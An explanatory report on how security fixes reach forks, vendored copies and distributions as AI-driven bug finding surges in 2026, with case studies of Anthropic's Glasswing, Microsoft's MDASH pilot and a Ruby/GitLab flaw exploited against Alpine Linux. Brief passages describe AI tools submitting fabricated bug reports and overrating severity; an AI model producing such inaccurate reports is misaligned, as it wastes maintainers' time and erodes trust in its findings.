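# Getting security fixes to forks and copied code when AI finds bugs faster than people patch

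## How a security fix travels from a project to its copies

Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of open-source software, and much of it exists in more than one place. A camera maker puts a video library inside its product. A Linux distribution packages a web server for its users. A research group copies an emulator and develops the copy separately for ten years. When the original developers fix a security flaw, they fix it in their own code, and each copy keeps the flaw until somebody changes that copy too.

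The original project is the upstream, and any software that contains its code is downstream. Moving fixes downstream has long been slow, manual work. People now use AI to find flaws, to search for copies that still have them, to adapt fixes to old code, and to work out from a published fix how to attack anyone who has not installed it. The question is whether, on balance, AI shortens or lengthens the time that copies stay exposed.

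### Commits, branches and releases

Developers record each change as a commit in a version control system, nearly always Git. Git identifies a commit by its hash, a long string computed from the files, the message and the preceding commit. The same commit therefore has the same hash in every repository, and any alteration produces a different one. A branch is a line of commits that developers extend separately from the others. To publish a release, developers pick a commit and give it a version number such as 2.4.3.

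Larger projects maintain several branches because many users cannot move to the newest version at once. New features go into the newest branch, while older release branches get only repairs until the project declares them at end of life and stops issuing fixes. A fix in the upstream project therefore usually begins as one commit on the newest branch, and somebody has to apply it to the older ones. Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution to companies, calls it backporting when it takes a security fix from the most recent upstream version and applies it to an older version that it ships.

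### Ways of reusing code

The simplest route for a fix is through a declared dependency. A project lists the name and version of each library it needs in a file, and a package manager downloads them. When a library's maintainers release a fix, the project's developers update the version number, rebuild and ship. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot compare these lists with databases of known flaws, so someone usually gets a warning.

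A fork is a separate repository that began as a copy of another and usually keeps the original's earlier history. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes social forks, which contributors make to propose changes upstream, from hard forks, which become distinct software. Social forks tend to be short-lived, though some acquire users of their own. More than 40% of the repositories on GitHub are forks. To get a fix, a fork's maintainers have to merge upstream's recent commits or pick out the one commit they need. This takes a single command in a week-old fork, but the commit may not apply at all in a hard fork whose developers have rewritten the surrounding code.

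Some projects copy a library's source files into their own tree, creating a vendored copy. Others use a Git submodule, which points to a specific commit in the library's repository and preserves its history. C and C++ have no central package registry, and most projects in those languages include libraries in one of these two ways, according to *Introducing broad C/C++ support*, an announcement from the open vulnerability database OSV. A vendored copy has no Git history and often no version label, so somebody has to remember where the files came from and replace or patch them by hand.

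Distributions such as Debian compile upstream code into packages and keep each package at roughly one version for the life of a release. Their maintainers backport the fix to that version, and users receive it with their ordinary system updates. A container image bundles an application with the operating-system packages it needs, as they were when the image was built. Fixing a package in the distribution doesn't change existing images, so the owner of each image has to rebuild it, and operators then have to replace the running containers.

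These arrangements can be nested. An image can contain a distribution package that contains a vendored library, and a fix to the library then has to get through every layer.

### One fix, five steps

Tern, an invented example, is a library that reads image files. Version 2.1.0 added a function that uses the width given in a file's header without checking it, so a crafted image can overwrite memory. Tern's developers add the missing check in version 2.4.3 and in 2.3.8, which belongs to the one older branch they still support. A Linux distribution ships Tern 2.2.5, which also has the bug, but Tern's developers won't fix it there because they no longer support the 2.2 branch.

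Someone at the distribution must first learn of the flaw, most often through its CVE identifier, a public number for one vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities, which are organizations authorized by the CVE Program, assign these numbers and publish a record for each under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Tern's number can be CVE-1900-4242, since the 2024 edition of those rules reserved the prefix CVE-1900- for made-up examples. Large distributions sometimes learn of a flaw before it is published, because they belong to a private mailing list whose members prepare fixes during that period, called an embargo. Small forks don't get this early notice, and upstream may not know they exist. If nobody requests a CVE number, even an attentive maintainer can miss the fix among hundreds of ordinary commits.

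The next step is to decide whether the copy has the flaw. *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports a talk in which the Debian developer Samuel Henrique explained how volunteers do this. They read the CVE description, search for the commit that introduced the bug and check which packaged versions contain it. Tern 2.2.5 came after 2.1.0, so it probably has the flaw. This triage is difficult because there are so many CVEs. The CVE Program's members published 40,274 in 2024, and Debian fixed 2,046 in its stable release. Henrique also warned that a version may be vulnerable even if the CVE description doesn't list it. Upstream developers may have checked only the versions they support, and left out 2.2.5 for that reason.

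The third step is to adapt the patch to the older version. The distribution does this instead of shipping 2.4.3 because a new release may also contain changes that disrupt users' systems. Red Hat gives an old example, from when it shipped version 2.0.40 of the Apache web server and Apache released security fixes in 2.0.43. The new version also changed the interface for add-on modules, so every administrator who upgraded would have had to recompile those modules or get new ones from their suppliers. In such cases, Red Hat isolates the fix from the other changes, checks it for side effects and applies it to the old version. According to its security FAQ, Debian also makes as few changes as possible and is strictest about libraries, whose interfaces must stay exactly the same.

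For Tern this might mean moving one line. But the function may have been structured differently in 2.2.5, or the new check may call a helper that was only added in 2.4. Debian's *Understanding and Dealing With LTS Differences*, a guide for the team that looks after its oldest supported releases, describes cases where the code has changed so radically that the existing patch is too disruptive to use. The team then has to devise a new mitigation from scratch, at substantial risk. Upstream developers can also make the problem harder by their choice of fix. Henrique gave the example of developers deleting support for a network protocol because of a flaw in it. A stable distribution normally can't take a feature away from its users, so Debian weighs the harm of removal against the harm of the flaw, and sometimes leaves the flaw in place until the next release.

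The fourth step is testing and release. Debian's team builds the new package for all the processor architectures that the stable release supports, uploads it and publishes an advisory. Fixes for severe flaws go out through a dedicated security repository, while those for lesser flaws wait for the next scheduled update of the stable release, which may be up to two months away. The main problems at this step are delays and regressions, in which a fix closes the hole but breaks something else.

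Last, users have to install the fix. An update replaces the file on disk, but a running program can keep using the old code in memory until someone restarts it. Debian's FAQ recommends a tool for finding such programs. Henrique thought machines that hadn't been updated in a long time were a bigger risk than zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

### Version ranges, and what scanners get wrong

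Organizations rarely follow these steps for each piece of software they run. Instead, they use a scanner, which lists the software on a machine or in a repository and looks it up in a vulnerability database. The lookup requires machine-readable records of which versions have each flaw. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is both a file format for these records and a public database of them.

*Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) describes each range as a timeline of events. An "introduced" event marks the version where the flaw begins, and a "fixed" event marks the version that repairs it. If nobody knows the repaired version, "last_affected" gives the last version known to be vulnerable, and "limit" caps the range. Tern's record would contain four events: introduced 2.1.0, fixed 2.3.8, introduced 2.4.0, fixed 2.4.3. The second "introduced" is needed because the 2.4 branch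 began without the fix. To test a version, software goes through the events in order, marking the version vulnerable at each introduction it has reached and not vulnerable at each fix it has reached. Version 2.4.1 has reached 2.1.0 (vulnerable), 2.3.8 (not vulnerable) and 2.4.0 (vulnerable), so it is vulnerable. Version 2.3.9 has reached only the first two events, so it is not.

Ranges can also be defined by commits. A commit counts as earlier than another if it is one of the other's ancestors, so in the simple case a copy is vulnerable when its history includes the commit that introduced the flaw but not the one that fixed it. This suits forks much better than version numbers do, since a fork's developers may number its releases however they like. But the database of affected commits is built by crawling the upstream repository. Commits added by a fork's own developers have hashes that don't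 exist upstream, and as Lefeuvre and colleagues point out, a query about one of them wrongly returns no vulnerabilities.

The CVE system has a similar gap. Under the 2024 rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one CVE number. Otherwise, a flaw in a popular library would have hundreds. But a record only has to name one affected product, so it can satisfy the rules and omit nearly every copy. Since April 2026, a downstream supplier has been able to add information about its own products to an upstream record. Siemens lobbied for this change and describes it in *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS*. The change helps with suppliers who know what they ship and have staff to report it.

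Now suppose a scanner reads only names and version numbers, and compares them with Tern's record.

| Copy of Tern | Has the flaw? | Result of a version-only scan |
|---|---|---|
| Web application that declares Tern 2.4.1 as a dependency | Yes | Vulnerable (correct) |
| Distribution package 2.2.5, with the backported fix | No | Vulnerable (wrong) |
| Month-old container image with package 2.2.5, no fix | Yes | Vulnerable (correct) |
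| Game engine with Tern 2.1.4 copied into its source tree | Yes | Nothing reported |
| Gannet 7.0, a hard fork of Tern | Yes | Nothing reported |

The package and the image get the same warning though only one is safe, so an administrator can't tell from the warning whether the fix is there. This happens often with real software. CyberDefenders' *What Is Backporting?* describes the case of PHP 5.3, which upstream stopped supporting in August 2014. When a memory flaw, CVE-2014-3670, came to light that October, Red Hat backported the fix to the PHP 5.3 it was still shipping. A scanner that goes by the version number "5.3" flags the repaired machines anyway. These false alarms waste time and, worse, staff who get used to dismissing them are likely to dismiss a real warning too.

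The well-known remedy for distribution packages is to use the distribution's own data. Debian runs a public tracker, and Red Hat publishes machine-readable advisories that list the exact package build that fixed each CVE. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) describes a newer field in the OSV format that links a distribution's advisory to the upstream CVE it addresses, so a scanner can show one entry instead of several. Some false alarms remain even with this data. Henrique estimated that roughly 20% of the CVEs reported in Debian container images are false positives of another kind, in which the flaw is in a package's source code but not in the compiled program.

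Vendored copies are harder to find because no package list mentions them. OSV's scanner tries to estimate which version of a library the copied files came from, then looks up that version's known flaws. In OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, it found known flaws in bundled copies of six other libraries, including one in OpenEXR with a 2020 identifier and one in libtiff with a 2023 identifier. The estimate depends on the quality of the data behind it, and Google's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles* warns that the results may leave out some vulnerabilities. Other methods go further by comparing the code itself.

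The supply of version data has become less certain. Many scanners relied on the US National Vulnerability Database, whose staff aimed to add product lists and severity scores to every CVE. On April 15, 2026, NIST, the agency that runs the database, began to add these only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). OSV has since stopped waiting for those additions and now takes records straight from the CVE Program, but only where it can identify an open-source repository and match the versions to its tags or commits (Lowe, 2026, *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*).

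### Backport lag and one-day vulnerabilities

Backport lag is the time between a fix becoming public upstream and reaching a given downstream version. During that time, the downstream version has a one-day vulnerability (a play on "zero-day"), which is a publicly known flaw that has been fixed upstream but not yet in that version. Attackers don't have to find the flaw themselves, because the upstream fix shows them which lines were wrong.

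The lag can be very short. After an attacker planted a backdoor in the XZ compression library in 2024, Debian's fix took about 24 hours to reach its testing distribution. In other cases, the fix may never arrive. The developers of the emulator QEMU fixed CVE-2019-13164, a high-severity flaw. PANDA, a program-analysis platform that started as a hard fork of QEMU, inherited the flaw, and the PANDA history that Lefeuvre and colleagues examined for their 2026 paper does not contain the fixing commit.

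If λ flaws a month become public in code that a copy contains, and each stays open there for an average of W months, the copy has about λ × W one-day vulnerabilities at any moment. For example, five flaws a month with a two-month lag make ten. If AI triples the rate at which people find and publish flaws, the lag has to fall to about three weeks to keep the number at ten. The lag will probably grow instead, because in most projects the same few people triage the reports, adapt the patches and test the results. Still, the flaws were already in the code, and they can't be fixed until someone finds them.

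## The 2026 surge in AI-found bugs and the queue of fixes behind it

By October 29, 2026, the year's total of published vulnerabilities (CVEs) had reached 88,601, up 125.3% from the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for open-source maintainers. Better AI models are one reason. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links this change to better bug reports.

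More people can also send reports, because anyone can set up an autonomous agent to search projects for bugs and submit what it finds. Many of the people doing this can't answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. He said some now get hundreds at once.

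A flaw goes through four stages before downstream projects can take the fix from a release: somebody finds it, somebody checks whether it is real and dangerous (triage), a developer writes the fix, and the project ships it. AI has made finding flaws very cheap. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each came to about 1,780 hours and $128,000, not including the work of fixing anything.

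### Report volumes at curl, Linux and Firefox

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In a talk on October 6, 2026, he described two waves of AI reports. The first consisted largely of fabrications, such as crashes that never happened in functions that don't exist. On February 1, 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to discourage these fabrications. The second wave continues and is harder to handle because most of the reports have some substance. Stenberg argues that AI tools are good at finding bugs but weak at telling whether a bug matters for security, and several people often run the same tools and report the same bug. Vulnerability reports have surged at curl, but ordinary bug reports and proposed code changes have not.

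The curl project expects three times as many confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 as in any earlier year, according to the developer newsletter writer Aymen. The project has also kept changing how it accepts reports. In February it returned to the reporting platform HackerOne after a trial of GitHub's private advisories, according to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*. Since October 26 it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI. This saves curl's developers some work, but these flaws can become public before upstream has a fix, let alone anyone with a copy.

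The Linux kernel's security team used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, according to Aymen. That is at least eight times as many, even counting only working days. The kernel developers responded by moving AI-found bugs to a public channel, so that people can see what others have already reported and avoid sending duplicates. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* recommends the same to other projects, arguing that a private channel that works for one bug a week breaks down at ten a day.

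Stenberg's list for spring 2026 shows Firefox fixing 271 vulnerabilities and Chrome fixing 127, up from 30. Aymen estimates that Firefox had around 500 more CVEs than normal over three months. Mozilla and Google can handle a burst like this because they employ security engineers and update their users' browsers automatically. Maintainers of other browsers built on Firefox's code have to merge the same fixes with much smaller teams.

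Volunteer projects have less spare capacity. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects and assigns CVE numbers for them, suspended its security work from September 17 to October 6, 2026 to give people a rest. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the foundation published no CVEs during those weeks, yet September was still its busiest month on record, with 34. Incoming reports fell only slightly below their usual level, and they had to wait until the volunteers returned.

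### Project Glasswing: 5,087 reports and 629 patches

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The project gives selected companies and open-source organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. The flaws those partners find in their own products mostly stay private, but Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the counts on a dashboard.

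By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, and 97 had been patched, according to counts that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

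Far more findings are still waiting to be reported. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, counting every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any review. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step" and says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. The outside firms had checked 1,862 of the reports it did send. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without that check, so some of the 4,458 unpatched reports are probably false alarms.

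On October 8 Anthropic opened *OSS Scanner*, which skips the review for projects that ask for it and sends them the model's findings as soon as a scan is done. This shifts triage to the maintainers. The results at curl were poor. Of the 34 published reports covered in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

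That figure and the 94.2% success rate are hard to reconcile because they measure different things. The outside firms count a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it because it poses no threat in practice. They have also reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

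VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues that the record is much worse than Anthropic's totals suggest. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings in the same period. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. KIberblick points out that Anthropic's 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. The ledger is a poor guide to the monthly pace because Anthropic updates it in batches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that it had gone without an update from May 22 until shortly before his September article.

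VulnCheck also takes the jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports sit in the queue. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) contradicts this, since an entry counts as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Still, the criticism doesn't depend on the lower fix count, because even with 629 patches, seven out of eight reports have no known fix.

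A fork whose maintainers watch only for CVE numbers will probably miss some of the 629 patches. Anthropic lists 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories across all its findings, some of which have both, and says that maintainers have shipped other fixes with no advisory. VulnCheck searched more widely, including kernel commits, and found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic. This is about 0.5% of the year's total, so Glasswing alone explains very little of the rise in CVEs.

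SRLabs describes an early example from February 2026, before Glasswing. Anthropic had announced more than 500 serious flaws and described three of them. Joe Malcolm, a reader of the same security mailing list, looked up the three and found that none seemed to have a CVE number and two of the fixes weren't in any release.

### The MDASH pilot: from thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried sending maintainers far fewer reports and putting more work into each one. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) presented the results on November 17. The pilot used a Microsoft project, code-named MDASH, that finds vulnerabilities with AI, and turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one finding in twenty reached a maintainer.

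商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the two steps of the filtering. After a Microsoft security model scanned the code, GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand whether the remaining problems were real, and worked out a specific fix for each one before anybody contacted the project. They spent about two days per project, or 12 days in all, averaging roughly eight finished reports a day as a team.

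The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By November 15 their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in an official release. FORGE Lab had also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes from that work, and the researchers built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

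KIberblick runs a small AI bug-hunting project of its own, KIberschutz, which cross-checks every finding before it sends a report. The fix rates of these programs differ widely:

| Program | Reports sent | Fixed upstream | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, by May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Glasswing, by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| MDASH pilot, by November 15 | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel, by November 11 | 59 | 38 | 64% |
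| KIberschutz, by November 11 | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

Careful checking probably explains part of the difference, but the programs also differ in other ways. All six projects in the pilot had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so they may have had more time for security work than most. They also averaged about 16 reports each, and nobody knows whether they would still have fixed 56% if they had received 160 each. The pilot moved much of the triage from maintainers to Microsoft's researchers, and someone would have to pay more researchers to do the same for thousands of projects.

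### Is the fix the quick part?

Stenberg says in his talk that every report takes hours to days to assess, that the better-written ones take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once his team has confirmed the problem. If curl's developers spent four hours on each of the 25 reports they have judged so far, they would have spent 100 hours on triage to confirm six low-severity vulnerabilities, or nearly 17 hours for each one. Writing a patch could take a whole working day and still take less time than that. An ImageMagick maintainer gave 商傳媒 a lower figure of 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report before starting on the fix, and said that the pilot's reports made this much faster.

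Triage does not seem to be the only obstacle. The pilot should have removed it, since researchers had confirmed all 99 flaws and proposed a fix for each, but 44 were still open on November 15. Some of those reports may have been recent. But a maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library, said that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but fixing them, which depends entirely on the maintainers' limited time. Anthropic also warns on its dashboard that patches take a long time to create.

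These accounts are compatible if Stenberg means hours of work and the others mean calendar time. A fix that takes two hours can wait six weeks until someone has time to do it. Releasing the fix adds another delay. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had shipped by mid-November, so downstream projects that take only released versions couldn't yet get the other 41.

Stenberg is also talking about developers fixing their own current code, which they know well. Backporting the same fix to older or restructured code is often harder. AI can draft the backport, though some AI-written patches fail. So his observation is a reasonable guide to upstream work but probably too optimistic for old or heavily modified copies.

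### The queue in a downstream copy

A fork can port only the fixes that exist, so upstream's backlog has limited how many its copies have to port. Glasswing's patched total grew by 532 between May and November, or about 100 a month across hundreds of projects. At that average rate, most copies would have few fixes to port, but fixes tend to cluster in particular projects. Anthropic's published CVE records include 13 for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that device makers often build into their products, and one of these bugs lets an attacker forge certificates for any website. A device maker with a modified copy of wolfSSL has to deal with every bug that affects its version. If upstream projects clear their backlogs faster, perhaps with AI's help, their copies will have more fixes to port each month.

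By the formula in the previous section, a hypothetical fork that receives 10 relevant fixes a month and takes three months to ship each one has 10 × 3 = 30 open one-day vulnerabilities at any time. If arrivals triple to 30 a month, that number rises to 90, and the maintainers would have to cut the lag to one month to keep it at 30.

Keeping the lag at three months assumes that the maintainers can port 30 fixes a month. If they can port only 15, the backlog grows by 15 every month instead of holding steady. Starting from 30 open holes, the fork has 120 after six months and 210 after a year. If the maintainers take fixes in order of arrival, the wait for a new one is the backlog divided by 15, which is two months at the start and 14 months a year later. The wait grows even though they are porting more than the 10 fixes a month they ported before the surge.

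Maintainers could port the serious fixes first. If half of the 30 are serious, porting 15 a month is just enough to keep up with those, and the rest never get ported. This is sensible, but it depends on accurate severity ratings, and attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Maintainers can also skip fixes for features that their copy doesn't include, but they have to examine each fix to find out. Aymen expects the surge to favor software that follows upstream closely, because its users get the fix in the version they already run. For some forks, then, the easiest option may be to give up their own changes and return to upstream's current version.

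The usual rules for publishing vulnerabilities take little account of these delays. Under the convention Anthropic described in May, finders publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. A fork that takes three months to adopt a patch would therefore stay vulnerable for about six weeks after the details came out, and attackers can study the public fix even earlier. Forks are also less likely to get help finding flaws in code their own developers added, because OSS Scanner typically excludes forks unless they are clearly distinct from the original and important enough to qualify on their own.

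## Ruby, GitLab and Alpine Linux: a fix that missed a server in October 2026

For about a month in the autumn of 2026, GitLab's copy of the programming language Ruby had security fixes that Ruby's own releases lacked. GitLab, a company that ships Ruby inside its product, began fixing its copy on September 23, but Ruby's releases didn't contain all the fixes until October 23. Between those dates, someone attacked an Alpine Linux server and nearly succeeded. Alpine is a small distribution that many container images use as their base.

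The flaws were in Onigmo, the part of Ruby that handles regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text such as dates. A program compiles each pattern into an internal form before searching with it. Onigmo began as a fork of an older engine, Oniguruma, and its code is now part of Ruby's source tree. GitLab ships Ruby, so a bug in Onigmo reaches a GitLab server through two layers of copying.

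GitLab's software stores source code and runs automated builds and tests on it. Customers can use GitLab.com or install the software on their own servers. A project's members control the builds by writing a configuration file, which can contain regular expressions. GitLab passes these expressions to Ruby to compile, so anyone who can write such a file can choose which expressions Onigmo processes.

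### GitLab patches its own copy of Ruby

On September 23, GitLab released fixes for two flaws that allowed a logged-in user to run code on the server. It rated both 9.9 out of 10 for severity. On October 12 it fixed a third, CVE-2026-97229, which required no account and got the maximum score of 10.0. A fourth, CVE-2026-110264, followed on October 21 with the same score. The Hacker News' *Ruby Fixes Three Regex Engine Bugs* (2026) credits a researcher known as joaxcar with reporting all four to GitLab's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

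Smith (2026), in *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine*, reports that the October 12 release fixed 24 vulnerabilities and that GitLab.com was already running the patched code. People who ran their own servers still needed the fix for CVE-2026-97229, which was unusual because GitLab had patched Ruby instead of its own code. The patch covered only the Ruby inside GitLab's official packages and container images.

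GitLab's public record of the flaw did not show this. The record, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-97229* (2026) reproduces, gives the cause as "insufficient regular expression validation" and does not mention Ruby or Onigmo. It lists only the 19.2, 19.3 and 19.4 series as affected, and 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 as the fixed versions. An administrator reading it would naturally conclude that GitLab 19.3.5 was safe.

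The start of that range is also doubtful. GitLab supports its current monthly release and the previous two, and on October 12 the oldest of these was 19.2. So the range may only show which versions GitLab checked, the problem Henrique warned about at Debian. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) accepts the range as stated and calls the October 21 flaw the first of the four to affect versions before 19.2.

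That fourth flaw dated back to GitLab 7.0, released in 2014. GitLab fixed it in seven release branches at once. Four of those were older than its policy covers, and GitLab patches such branches only for severe issues. People who had upgraded on October 12 had to upgrade again nine days later.

GitLab planned to keep the details of the October 12 flaw private for 30 days, according to OpenNET's *Уязвимость в GitLab, допускающая удалённое выполнение кода* (2026), a Russian news report. But the security company Rapid7 published a technical analysis of the flaw within that time, and a demonstration of the attack was online before Ruby's releases of October 23.

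### Alpine upgrades twice and stays vulnerable

Alpine Linux builds its packages from aports, a repository on its GitLab server. The project's *GitLab security incident* (2026) describes day by day what happened on that server.

On October 13, Alpine's administrators meant to upgrade the server to GitLab 19.3.5, which had the fix, but installed 19.3.4. The day before, OpenNET had listed 19.3.4 as the fixed version, but Alpine's report doesn't give the cause of the mistake.

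A week later, on October 20, an attacker registered an account and began probing the server. The main attack came the next day. Over the two days, the attacker's build configurations crashed GitLab's worker processes eight times, and in four of those crashes the exploit got partway before failing. Users saw error pages and failed builds. The attacker also downloaded the GitLab container image that Alpine publishes, which Alpine's team takes as a sign that the attacker was adapting the exploit to that exact build.

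On October 22 the administrators upgraded to GitLab 19.3.6, which was safe according to GitLab's CVE record. But Alpine builds its own GitLab image, and that image used standard Ruby, so the upgrade replaced GitLab's code and left the flawed Onigmo in place.

The mistake on October 13 probably made no difference to this flaw, because GitLab 19.3.5 on standard Ruby would have been vulnerable too. The administrators also could not have solved the problem that day by updating Ruby, because the Ruby project had not yet released a fixed version. They would have had to learn that GitLab's fix was a Ruby patch, obtain the patch and build Ruby themselves. The other option was to stop strangers from registering accounts or submitting build configurations, which is awkward for a project that depends on volunteers.

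On October 23, Alpine's administrators blocked the attacker's account, and Ruby published its fixed releases. The attacker tried to get back in on October 25 and 26 but failed. On October 26 the administrators discovered that the server was still vulnerable, and the next day they closed it to everyone except developers and build machines. The server had remained vulnerable for 15 days after GitLab published its fix. No Ruby 3.3 or 3.4 release contained the fix for the first 11 of those days. Alpine could have installed a fixed release during the last four but didn't know it needed to.

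Other users of Alpine's GitLab image had the same problem. On October 27, Alpine published a new image with Ruby 3.3.13 under the old label, 19.3.6. Anyone who had downloaded "19.3.6" before that date had a vulnerable copy with the same version number as the fixed one.

### What Alpine could and could not rule out

An attacker who controlled this server might have been able to insert malicious code into Alpine's packages, and from there into other people's container images. This was more worrying because Alpine had published four stable releases on October 21, the day of the main attack, including the files that go into its official Docker images.

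To check for tampering, Alpine's team compared the server's contents with a developer's own copy of the repository and the copies on all 45 build machines, none of which the attacker could have reached. Every commit to aports from October 20 to 22 had arrived through a recorded push by a known developer. Every package built from October 20 to 24 came from published commits, as did the four releases. The keys that sign packages and releases had never been on the server. This is strong evidence against tampering in the period it covers, but the server stayed vulnerable until October 27, and the team was still checking the later days when Alpine published its report on October 28.

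The evidence about the server itself is weaker. The team found no unexpected files, keys or processes, and no sign in the web logs that private data had gone to the attacker. However, a successful exploit would have caused no crash and left no trace in those logs. The background job logs from the day of the attack and the old container's file system were gone. Neither Alpine nor its hosting provider had recorded outgoing network connections, which might have shown stolen data leaving.

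If the attack succeeded, the attacker could have taken users' email addresses, password hashes, two-factor secrets, credentials for other systems, private repositories and confidential issues. Alpine's team therefore treated the server as compromised. They rebuilt it from scratch, replaced GitLab's secret keys, reset every password and reopened the server on October 29.

Alpine now intends to install critical GitLab fixes within a day. That alone wouldn't have helped in October, because a prompt upgrade would have left the same Ruby in place. More relevantly, Alpine has promised to check each GitLab release for patches to Ruby or other components that Alpine's own build must apply. It also plans to record outgoing connections, keep logs for more than 14 days and sign its release tags so that people can verify releases without relying on the GitLab server.

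### Ruby's releases of October 23

The Ruby project explained its side in Ruby's *Regexp compilation fixes* (2026). The four CVEs came from three bugs. The advisory lists the change that repaired each one and the first release in each series to include it:

| Ruby's bug | GitLab's CVE | First fixed 3.3 release | First fixed 3.4 release | First fixed 4.0 release | Ruby's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
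| Double free after a parsing error in a pattern with alternatives | CVE-2026-89078 | 3.3.13 | 3.4.12 | 4.0.0 | #13332 |
| Integer overflow in the compiled pattern's size | CVE-2026-93577 and CVE-2026-97229 | 3.3.13 | 3.4.12 | 4.0.8 | #19020 |
| Internal ID numbers overflow when a pattern has many repeats | CVE-2026-110264 | 3.3.13 | 3.4.12 | 4.0.9 | #16801 |

An integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps around to a wrong value. Ruby's developers credit Johan Carlsson (joaxcar) with discovering the overflow in the size of a compiled pattern, and don't mention AI. GitLab gave the bug two CVE numbers, 19 days apart. The advisory doesn't explain the second number, but GitLab's September patch may have closed only one way of reaching the bug.

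Ruby 4.0.9, 3.4.12 and 3.3.13 came out on October 23, and the 3.4 and 3.3 series had none of the fixes before then. Users of those two series waited 30 days after GitLab's fixes for the two September CVEs, 11 days for CVE-2026-97229 and two days for CVE-2026-110264. Users of the 4.0 series got one fix earlier that week, in version 4.0.8.

GitLab had reported the bugs to Ruby's developers, who thank it for coordinating the fixes, but the advisory doesn't explain why the releases came out at different times. GitLab had good reason to hurry because its customers' servers had a flaw of maximum severity. But releasing first put people who ran standard Ruby at risk, because attackers could compare GitLab's new packages with its old ones to find the bugs before those users had a fix to install.

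### A repair that stayed in one branch for ten months

A double free occurs when a program frees the same block of memory twice, which can corrupt the data it uses to keep track of memory. Ruby 4.0.0 included the fix for the double free when it came out on December 25, 2025, so the change must have been in Ruby's public repository before then. The 3.4 and 3.3 series got it on October 23, 2026, a backport lag of at least 302 days.

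For the first nine months of that time, nobody published the bug as a vulnerability. GitLab was exposed in September only because it shipped a Ruby older than 4.0. After GitLab issued its CVE, anyone could learn that the bug was dangerous, but users of Ruby 3.4 and 3.3 waited another month for a release with the fix.

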